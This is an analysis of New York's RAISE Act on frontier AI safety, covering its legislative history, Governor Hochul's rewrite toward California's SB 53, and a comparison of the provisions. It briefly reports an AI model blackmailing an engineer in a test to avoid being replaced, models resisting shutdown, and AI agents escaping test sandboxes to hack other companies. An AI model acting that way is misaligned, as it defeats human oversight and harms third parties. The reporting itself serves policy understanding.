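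He gave WRVO a fuller answer a few days later, saying that AI policy should in many ways be federal, but that "the feds are taking their time" and states could experiment in the meantime. Congress was considering a law that would have stopped the states without setting any federal rules instead. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May. According to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*, more than fifty New York legislators wrote to the Speaker of the House to oppose it. A US Senate committee softened the ban so that states could regulate AI if they gave up federal broadband money, and on 1 July the full Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

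This was a good reason not to wait, but it doesn't resolve the worry about conflicting rules. Print A made that worry slightly worse by stating that the act's duties were "cumulative" with those under any other law, so a company that had met an equivalent federal or Californian requirement would still have had to meet New York's separately. A sponsor who preferred a national standard could have written a clause accepting compliance with one. Congress could override the state, but only by passing a law.

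The coalition's complaint about New York's reach was partly right. The act covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", so a California company with no office in New York would have had to comply if it offered its model there. States routinely regulate out-of-state sellers this way, but a frontier developer can hardly write one safety plan for New Yorkers and another for everyone else.

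### Whether the danger is real

The coalition called the bill premature. Its signatories wrote that the sponsors hadn't shown that the benefits would outweigh the compliance costs and lost innovation, as anyone proposing a sweeping new rule must. Lester Chang, a Brooklyn Republican who said he had some training in the field, was blunter in the Assembly. He could see AI being used in marketing, fashion and animation, and by criminals to run scams and steal secrets. "But I don't see deaths," he said.

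Chang's list of harms resembled the one in Gounardes's press release, where three of the four examples were scams, hacking and spying on protesters. Bores told Chang that the bill was more concerned with bioterrorism. When Michael Novakhov, another Republican, asked what problems the bill was meant to prevent, Bores again named bioterrorism and added that models sometimes resist being shut down, even by blackmailing their developers.

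The blackmail occurred in a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025. Its model Claude Opus 4 worked for an invented company and read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. This result supports requiring developers to test models for such behavior before release, because a developer that hadn't run the test wouldn't have known about it. It doesn't show how likely a model is to do this in ordinary use, let alone that people would die.

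Norber worried that the bill might frighten people, with New York "admitting that we need to protect ourselves from biological warfare". Requiring safety plans would publicly signal that the state took the danger seriously. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether the danger is real, so the objection adds little to Chang's.

Bores had a better answer on costs. He told members more than once that an opposition memo, apparently by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee. One salary is trivial for a company that has spent $100 million on computing, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with the coalition's talk of "unworkable burdens". But it came from one analyst, not a developer. It also doesn't show what the ban on risky releases would cost, since a company that had to hold back a model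 for six months would lose far more than a salary.

The opponents' claims about the bill's harms were no better supported. The coalition wrote that these harms were "all too real", but it gave figures only for the size of New York's startup sector, not for how much the bill would shrink it.

The signatories' strongest objection was to an exemption for Empire AI, a research consortium based at the University at Buffalo that Hochul had championed. They asked why any frontier models should be exempt if such models are inherently dangerous. Print A exempted accredited colleges and universities when they were doing academic research, though it did not name the consortium. But a pathogen recipe is just as dangerous if the model that produced it was trained by a university. The sponsors might have replied that no university could afford a model of that size, but then the exemption would have been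 unnecessary.

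## Why did Governor Hochul ask for California's wording?

Hochul publicly gave two reasons. In her approval memorandum, she objected that the June bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. In her signing announcement, she praised having a common standard with California when the federal government had set none. Neither reason contradicts the sponsors' evidence that advanced AI could do great harm. Reporters, lawyers and the sponsors have suggested other explanations: industry lobbying, a wealthy political fund's attacks on Bores, and President Trump's order against state AI laws. There is good evidence that all three pressures existed, but nobody has shown how much any of them influenced her.

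### Lobbying after the vote

The legislature held the bill for almost six months after passing it, and opponents used the time. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025, reported that two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, had asked Hochul for a veto. The Chamber wrote that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". Once Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, the industry also had a milder law to recommend. By December AI companies were urging Hochul to follow it, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). (One copy of that article has 2024 in its web address, but the events are those of December 2025.)

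The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was especially active. Transformer found that it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year. It had also spent over $100,000 since June on online ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

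In the New York State Senate release on the signing, the sponsors wrote that opponents had spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill. That may be true, but the sums reporters have itemized for New York are in the hundreds of thousands. The San Francisco Public Press described a multimillion-dollar campaign, but it was also counting efforts in California.

The bill also had many supporters. The San Francisco Public Press counted 73 letters in favor of the bill among the 79 that legislators received, and cited polls in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. Hochul therefore had little reason to think that voters wanted a weaker law.

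### The markup and the deal

The legislature delivered the bill on Tuesday 9 December, and Hochul sent back a copy the same day with every line crossed out. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, was the first to report that the replacement was SB 53 with minimal changes, citing two unnamed people who had read it. Her account is well supported, because *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reports that Bloomberg Government then saw the proposal.

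The markup removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It also gave companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents, and capped every fine at $1 million. "The message has been very clear: Take it or leave it," one of Lapowsky's sources said. Another saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it, since the same companies already had those duties in California.

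A month earlier, Bores had told Tech Brew (2025) that he felt good about the bill and that talks were continuing, but the talks now seemed to have stalled. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), a report by City & State journalists, cited three people who thought a veto was likely if the markup was Hochul's final offer. In public, the sponsors stayed polite. Bores called California's law a "good first step that states should build upon", according to WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025).

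Hochul made concessions in the last week. She still insisted on California's text as the base, but legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and a requirement that companies describe their safety measures "in detail", as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* reported. They also gained a new state office to oversee the law and a $3 million maximum fine for repeat violations. They didn't win back the ban, or the test that would have covered companies based on their computing spending rather than their revenue. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

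### The reasons Hochul gave

After her complaint about "adequate specificity" in Approval Memorandum No. 76, Hochul described the agreed changes, which she called "certain clarifications". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memorandum at length. Under the agreement, developers would publish frameworks "with standardized criteria to promote transparency" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an unrelated party had modified a model, the developer could explain the limits of what it knew about an incident.

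The word "clarifications" understates the change, which replaced the whole operative text. Hochul also listed the 72-hour deadline among the agreement's additions, although the June bill already had one and her own markup had proposed lengthening it.

Her objection about specificity fits the ban on risky releases. The June bill didn't say how much risk was unreasonable, and WSHU reported that lobbyists had made the same complaint to her. California's approach avoids this problem because the state holds each company to safety commitments the company wrote itself. But vagueness can't explain the other changes. A threshold of $100 million in computing costs is no vaguer than one of $500 million in revenue, and a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million fine.

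Hochul gave her second reason in her signing announcement. She said the law built on California's, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", and that the federal government had failed to protect the public (Axios). On 8 December she had told reporters that such rules should come from the federal government, but that it would be "devastating" if it took away the states' power to protect their citizens.

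*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) says that Hochul gave no public explanation for moving to California's text. This is slightly overstated, since she did say why a shared standard was desirable. But she didn't say why New York couldn't adopt California's standard and keep some stricter duties alongside it, which was the point the sponsors contested.

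Hochul did not question in any of these statements whether AI might help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, she called the result "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety", a phrase that implies there was some danger. Her stated objections concerned clarity and uniformity. She alluded to cost only in the phrase "compliance obligations" and gave no figure. The Chamber of Progress disputed the urgency, but Hochul didn't repeat its argument. She accepted the sponsors' premise, or at least saw no need to challenge it, and never explained why the danger justified California's duties but not New York's additional ones.

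### Why the sponsors accepted

In a January 2026 interview with the San Francisco Public Press, Gounardes said the governor's side had insisted on copying California. He said that he and Bores had failed to change their minds, but that he would try to fix it later. He was still happy with how the talks had ended.

His position was weak because a veto would have left New York with no law, and the legislature hardly ever overrides one. The deal gave him a law he could amend, an office with power to write rules, and a few duties stricter than California's. That was a good result compared with a veto but a heavy loss compared with the June bill, and the sponsors' public statements focused on the comparison with a veto. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores said they had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

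In one concession, Gounardes accepted California's rule that the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury. He had deliberately written the June bill to require a report before anyone was hurt, because he thought California's rule left a loophole. His communications director, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that they had seen such a theft as "enough of a red flag" to report on its own.

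In theory, legislators could have refused to pass the amendment, and the original June bill would have stayed in force because Hochul had signed it. Richling ruled this out, writing that the legislature would not be doing its job correctly if it hadn't acted by 19 March. A sponsor who broke a promise to pass an amendment would presumably find the governor much less willing to bargain over his next bill.

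### Industry money

Both sides raised money for Hochul's 2026 re-election campaign while she was considering the bill. Bores co-hosted an event on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000. The San Francisco Public Press, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, said Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC. There is no published total for the opponents' fundraising, so the amounts cannot be compared.

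Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, reported a theory that Hochul had delayed the bill to raise as much money as possible from both sides, and concluded that she had sided with the tech interests. The fundraisers are documented, but the motive is not, and Hochul held many contentious bills until December, as New York governors usually do. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions", but any governor's office would say this whether or not it was true.

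The close match between Hochul's markup and what the industry wanted is better evidence of influence. Samuels had publicly recommended copying California, because then "there would be a de facto national standard" (WSHU). When Hochul signed, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Hochul made nearly the same argument about a unified benchmark. But the wording doesn't show whether she adopted it because lobbyists pressed her or because she found it persuasive.

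Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had privately preferred some of the June bill's language to California's, and that Hochul's markup went further than the group had asked. If so, her office wanted more than Tech:NYC's approval. It may have wanted the safest available text, one that a large Democratic state had already enacted and that the biggest developers had agreed to accept. Phillips-Robins and Singer similarly guessed that California's framework seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

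Berman and Oberfield wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) that the views technology companies pressed on Hochul "led the governor to temper" the bill. Fox News reported that Bores also blamed pressure from big tech companies. His view deserves weight because he had been in the talks, but he was also running for Congress as the industry's opponent. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) described Hochul as having long steered between the demands of progressive groups and those of business. In the same batch of decisions, she signed limits on government use of AI and rejected a health-privacy bill. That pattern would explain her request without any special pressure over the RAISE Act.

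### The campaign against Bores

Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for a Manhattan seat in Congress. On 17 November, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that supported his bill, responded to news that he would be the first target of Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It had pledged $100 million, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

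The super PAC's first advertisement, which attacked the RAISE Act by name, came out in the week of Hochul's markup, more than six months before the primary. Lapowsky suggested that it might have been aimed at Hochul as well as at Manhattan voters. One of Lapowsky's sources, who had read the markup, said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," but offered no evidence about what Hochul was thinking. The ad probably came too late to shape a document her office sent the same week. The November threat did come early enough, and Hochul, who faced voters herself in 2026, could easily imagine becoming a target.

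Leading the Future later spent more than $7.6 million against Bores, while other super PACs spent about $6.5 million supporting him or attacking his rivals. He finished second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Hochul had made her decision six months earlier, so the result can't explain it. The result also doesn't show that the advertisements caused his loss, since he had well-funded support and several other opponents.

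### President Trump's order

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her markup, so the signing can't have caused the markup, though he had said that week that the order was coming. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", DWT reported, and set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

Adopting California's wording would have been an odd way to protect New York from that threat at the time, because a leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. The final order didn't mention SB 53, but Hochul couldn't be sure of that when she sent the markup. More plausibly, the order may have led her to California's wording because two large states would find it easier to defend one law together than two different laws separately.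 WSHU reported that Hochul acknowledged the order had become part of her decision-making, but she didn't say how it affected her decision.

Bores claimed on signing day that he and his allies had defeated Trump's attempt to stop the bill. Trump's order threatened litigation after a bill was signed, but it could not stop a governor from signing one. Phillips-Robins and Singer thought the administration could do little to block the law without Congress.

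### What one text saves, and what it costs

A company that faces a second, different state law pays for duplicated work, such as lawyers comparing definitions and staff filing separate reports. If the second law is stricter, the company also pays to meet its extra requirements, such as holding back a dangerous model. Identical texts remove both costs, but only the cost of duplicated work comes from having a patchwork of laws. The other comes from the extra safety requirements, which a legislature ought to judge on their own merits.

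The duplicated work is probably cheap for companies this large. The opposition memo that Bores cited on the floor estimated that complying with the June bill would take one full-time employee. If all fifty states passed laws that each took one more employee to comply with, at an assumed $200,000 a year, the total would be $10 million a year. That is 2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the amended act covers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

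A stricter rule also doesn't necessarily conflict with a looser one. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets a 15-day deadline too, so it can follow New York's rule everywhere. In the final deal, New York kept its shorter deadline, its higher repeat fine and its own office, and Phillips-Robins and Singer still concluded that developers weren't facing a substantial additional burden. Hochul didn't need to ask for 15 days to give companies the kind of uniformity that saves them serious money.

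Shared wording would save companies more where the two laws would otherwise define the same thing differently. Under the June bill, for example, an event might have counted as a safety incident in New York but not in California, and lawyers would have had three days to argue about it. A shared definition removes much of that doubt, but not all, because each state's regulator and courts can read the same words differently. New York's office can also add its own transparency rules.

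The sponsors worried that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling", as one of Lapowsky's sources put it. Copying California's text also meant adopting compromises on which New Yorkers had no vote. California's legislators had cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and removed outside audits after industry lobbying, according to the San Francisco Public Press. New York also copied the theft-of-weights rule, which the New York sponsor had identified as a mistake.

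Copying California's law also makes it harder to learn what a stricter rule would do. If California required only plans and reports while New York also banned unreasonably risky releases, officials elsewhere could see whether the ban delayed products, prevented accidents or did neither. Because the leading developers already had to obey California's law, Lapowsky called a copy "largely redundant", apart from giving New York's attorney general power to punish violations.

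A second enforcer has some value, particularly if the first is slow. A shared text may also spread more easily, and by February 2026 legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced bills that overlapped with it. California's law hasn't set a national limit so far, since Illinois went beyond it in July 2026 by requiring yearly outside audits. But New York hasn't restored the June bill's ban on risky releases, the provision for which Hochul's argument mattered most.

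### Hochul's position in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, six weeks before the election, Hochul appeared with Bores and Gounardes to announce the first full-time appointment to the new office. She said the state might consider a "kill switch", a way for a company or the government to turn off an AI model in an emergency. "This technology is changing at warp speed," she told reporters (Edwards 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). She called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", according to Spangler.

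Circumstances had changed since December. In several recent cases, developers' AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. That same month, executives of several major AI companies had called for an industry-wide slowdown.

Edwards called Hochul's announcement a "significant about-face" from her weakening of the act. Her tone had changed, but she had never denied the danger, and she did not propose restoring the ban or the higher fines. She was again moving alongside California, where Newsom had made a similar proposal. The White House replied to Hochul by warning against "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". She had argued for uniformity herself in December, and that argument now counted against her, as it will against any state that wants to go first.

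Others wanted to move faster. On the day of the announcement, Clark (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* on a new bill that would extend the RAISE Act's safeguards. In November, Hochul set up a state center where researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether they can produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*).

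Ten days later she vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users about possible inaccuracies. Legislators had passed it almost unanimously, and trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Hochul wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but found this bill an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might violate free-speech protections. Her objection to the June bill was similar, in that she accepted its aim but criticized its breadth. She was consistent across the two bills, but the industry had made the same objection to both.

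## What did the chapter amendment change, and how close is the result to California's law?

The June bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and made developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended act does neither, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large. Most of its definitions and duties match California's SB 53 word for word. New York added a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations, and an office that registers developers, charges them fees and can write rules.

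The chapter amendment became law with the same wording legislators introduced in January 2026. LegiPlex (2026), a bill-tracking service, shows S8828 passing one house on 28 January and the other on 11 March, and the bill number never gained the letter that marks an amended version. The New York State Senate's published copy of the Assembly bill, A9449, has the same text and drafting number, LBD00047-16-6.

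The table compares this text (New York State Senate, 2026) with the Senate's print B and with AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's law.

| | June bill | SB 53 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
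| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Required document | Safety protocol describing reasonable protections | Framework describing how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Framework describing "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
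| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments | Same as SB 53 |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm, or events showing an increased risk of it | Mostly events that have already hurt someone | Same as SB 53 |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
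| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Rulemaking | None | Only to accept federal reporting standards | General power, including new reporting duties |
| Takes effect | 90th day after becoming law | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### The loss of the ban

The amendment removed the three standards in the June bill that companies did not set for themselves: the ban on risky releases, the requirement to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against unreasonable risk, and the requirement that the protections in safety protocols be reasonable. Under those standards, a court could have compared a company's conduct with what a careful developer would do, whatever the company had promised.

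Under the amended act, a court would mainly decide whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives novices real help with a pathogen. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have sued over the release and asked a judge to stop it. Under the amended act, the developer may release the model if its framework allows the release and it publishes a summary of the risk assessment.

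If the framework forbids the release, the developer can change the framework and then has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. The act sets no standard for the justification, and it does not make clear whether the old version still binds the company during that time. In Bores's story of two competing companies, company A could lawfully cut its safety testing from six months to three by rewriting its framework. The change would be public, so customers and journalists could criticize it, but the state would have no obvious ground to object.

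The remedies are weaker too. The June bill let the attorney general seek court orders as well as fines, while the amended act mentions only fines. A court order is still possible, because the act preserves remedies under other laws and New York's attorney general can already ask courts to stop repeated illegality in business. But without the ban, a dangerous release isn't in itself illegal under the act.

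The change to test records gets less attention than the ban but may matter nearly as much. The June bill required a developer to record its specific tests and results, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amended act requires summaries of the assessments and their results, and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Readers of a summary can see what the company concluded, but they can't repeat the tests to check whether it was right.

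The June bill also gave the state access to the full safety protocol on request, with only the redactions federal law required. A developer must now keep its unredacted framework for five years, but the act gives no agency an express right to see it. The attorney general could presumably demand it during an investigation.

### "In detail" and "handles"

The most important difference in wording between the two states' laws is in the framework clause. California requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes how" it "approaches" ten subjects, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same ten. They include the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased weights, and the response to incidents.

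A company might satisfy California's law by writing that it takes a risk-based approach to protecting its weights and draws on industry standards. That describes an approach but hardly details how the company handles security, which would presumably require explaining who can access the weights, how everyone else is kept out, and how the company checks that the controls work. New York's attorney general could argue that a framework without this information isn't a "compliant document" and seek up to $1 million.

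Some lawyers have missed the difference. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* tells clients that the two laws "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports". The transparency report requirements are identical, but the framework requirements are not. The difference may not matter in practice if companies write one framework for both states and New York never challenges one for lack of detail.

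The act doesn't define "in detail", so the phrase is open to the same complaint of vagueness that Hochul made about the June bill. The June bill also used the phrase, for the description of a developer's testing. Companies may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The new office could write a rule on how much detail is enough.

### Where the amended act is broader

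The lower harm threshold is the simplest expansion. In the Assembly debate, Blumencranz objected that the bill would exclude a plane crash with 87 passengers. The amended act's threshold is more than fifty people, so a crash that killed 87 would meet it if a model caused the crash in one of the ways the act lists.

The amendment narrowed those routes in one way and widened them in another. Under the June bill, a model acting alone counted only if its conduct would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended act replaces that broad class with cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, so it no longer covers arson, for example, unless the arson falls under another heading. It also adds a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", even if the model does nothing criminal.

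The weapons provision now applies only if the model provides "expert-level assistance", and the act excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form. That exclusion could matter for biology. OpenAI's warnings concerned threats that experts already understand, so a developer might argue that its model only repeats published methods. That argument would be weaker if the model also found and corrected a novice's mistakes, which published papers don't do.

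The amended act also drops the June bill's cost test for frontier models. Leaving distilled models aside, the June bill covered a model only if

N > 10^26 and N × c > $100 million,

where N is the number of operations used in training and c is the price of one operation. At a price of $1 per billion billion operations, the two conditions are equivalent. If the price then halves, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations and remain outside the June bill. Computing tends to get cheaper, so the June bill's threshold would have risen over time without any vote to raise it. The amended act's threshold stays at 10^26, and it expressly includes computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving a model after its original training.

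The amended act requires more reporting on a company's internal use of its own models but has less power to prevent harm from that use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The June bill required no such regular reports, but it treated most internal use as deployment, so both the safety protocol and the ban applied. The amended act defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else, so internal use no longer counts.

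The amendment made the rule against false statements easier to enforce in one way. The June bill prohibited only knowingly false statements in or about the documents a developer produced under the law. The amended act covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which would include an executive's remark in an interview. The attorney general need not prove that the company knew the statement was false, but the company has a defense if it spoke reasonably and in good faith.

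### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a large developer's newest model, and there is no sign yet that anyone has used them.

The June bill counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Stealing the weights of a model that its developer already treated as able to help with biological weapons would probably have met that test, and the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the homeland security division. If the model were much weaker, the developer could have argued that the risk had not increased and that it had nothing to report.

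Under the amended act, the company does not have to report the theft, however dangerous the model, because the rule Gounardes accepted from California applies only once a theft has led to death or injury. The other kinds of critical safety incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The last could apply if the model had copied out its own weights, but not if human hackers took them.

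The act has a separate 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It doesn't help here, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If someone uses the stolen model to injure a person eight months later, the company must report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe this has happened. The state might not hear of the theft until someone has been hurt. The result is the same in California, except that the company would have 15 days to report.

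The company could still face a penalty for poor security, because its framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights and ignoring those controls would be a violation. But the attorney general would have to learn of the theft from a journalist, an employee or some other source.

New York may have a way to close this gap, which California lacks. The new office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and it could try to require developers to report serious thefts before anyone is hurt. A developer would probably argue that the office can't require reports by rule when the legislature chose not to require them, and it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

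### A developer with high costs and low revenue

Suppose a startup uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train its first model, at a computing cost of $150 million. It had $80 million in revenue last year, and no larger company controls it.

Under the June bill, this startup was a large developer, so every duty applied to it, including the ban on risky releases. A first violation could have cost it $10 million.

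Under the amended act, the startup is a "frontier developer" but not a large one. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that even these smaller companies must publish a transparency report with each new model. The startup's report needs only seven items, none of which concerns catastrophic risk: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The startup must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need to have a framework or register.

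Even the duties that remain have little force, because the attorney general can seek the act's penalties only against large frontier developers. If the startup concealed a fatal incident, it would break the law, but the act, like SB 53, provides no fine for it.

The revenue test also lags, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If the startup releases a very capable model in February 2027 and earns $2 billion from it that year, it doesn't become a large developer until January 2028, so it could sell the model for ten months without publishing a framework. A test based on computing spending would have identified the company before release.

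The revenue test has a reasonable purpose, which is to spare companies that can't easily afford compliance. Clark had a similar concern about smaller developers. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a rich company can't avoid the law by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that sells nothing. But computing is a better guide than revenue to what a model can do, and a startup that can spend $150 million on one model can probably afford to write a safety plan.

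The new test also brings in some developers. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $70 million would have fallen outside the June bill because the model cost too little, but the amended act covers it in full. The best-known developers spend and earn enough to meet either test, so for now the change mostly helps well-funded startups.

The amended act may also not cover a company that buys a frontier model and only runs it. Under the June bill, whoever bought the full rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The amended act has no such clause and defines a developer as someone who has trained a model or started to.

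### What New York added to California's model

California made its Office of Emergency Services responsible for incident reports. New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department wrote the state's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial firms. Those rules, which Bores had cited as a precedent, also require companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The department has long supervised large companies but has less experience judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

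A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The amended act therefore contains a ban on deployment, but the ban does not depend on the model's risk.

The statement lists the company's names, its addresses and three people the state can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so most would have nobody to list. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

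The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general might also treat a missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, which could cost the company another $1 million.

Developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't explain what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies registered, each would pay $500,000 under an equal split. Under a split by revenue, the largest companies would pay nearly all of it. Either way, the office's money doesn't have to come from the same budget as schools and roads. Many state AI programs lack secure funding like this. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes a November survey in which 56%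 of responding state technology officials had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called staffing a major challenge.

The June bill sent incident reports directly to the attorney general, who can sue. Now they go to the office, which must consider forwarding them but may decline. It may also share them with other governments. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed sending confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

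The office can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of New York's if the federal one is at least as strict, a power the law firm Davis Polk lists among the office's functions. This partly answers the opponents' complaint about overlapping rules, but it doesn't extend to other states' standards, so a developer covered by both New York's and California's laws would still have to report a serious incident to each state separately.

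### What New York left out

California's law has whistleblower protections, and New York's amended act has nothing comparable. California protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. New York's sponsors had removed their own employee section before the June vote, so the chapter amendment didn't cause this difference.

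New York also omitted California's yearly review of definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update terms such as "frontier model". If California's legislature acts on that advice, the two states' definitions will differ unless New York follows. New York's office can recommend changes to its own law, but its first annual report isn't due until 2028.

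The New York text exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium by name, which the industry coalition had complained about in May 2025. SB 53 has no equivalent of either exemption.

Copying also produced at least one apparent mistake. Both states meant to exempt developers' summaries about internal use from public records law. California's exemption refers to the section that requires the summaries. New York's drafters moved that requirement from section 1421 to section 1422, but their exemption still refers to section 1421. Someone seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them, although other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, would probably protect much of the content.

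*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the act as more in line with California's law but "a marked departure" in places. That seems fair. A company that already complies with SB 53 has done most of what New York requires, but it still needs a more detailed framework, a faster reporting procedure and a registration. Gounardes's claim that New York had passed the country's strongest law was reasonable on deadlines and fines, but not on whistleblower protections.

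The two states' laws may also diverge again. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models, StateScoop reported. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state AI laws, but its sponsors had not formally introduced it by November.

### The first steps in November 2026

The Department of Financial Services named its new office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register through the portal it opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes. The act's duties begin on that January date, although Chip Dispatch reported that the act took effect when the portal opened.

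A week later, Attorney General James announced an enforcement unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), within her office's Economic Justice Division (James, 2026, *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*). Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in that division, heads the unit.

DIGIT receives registrations and incident reports, and can itself impose the $1,000-a-day penalty after a hearing. ASSET leads enforcement of the act, and only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties.

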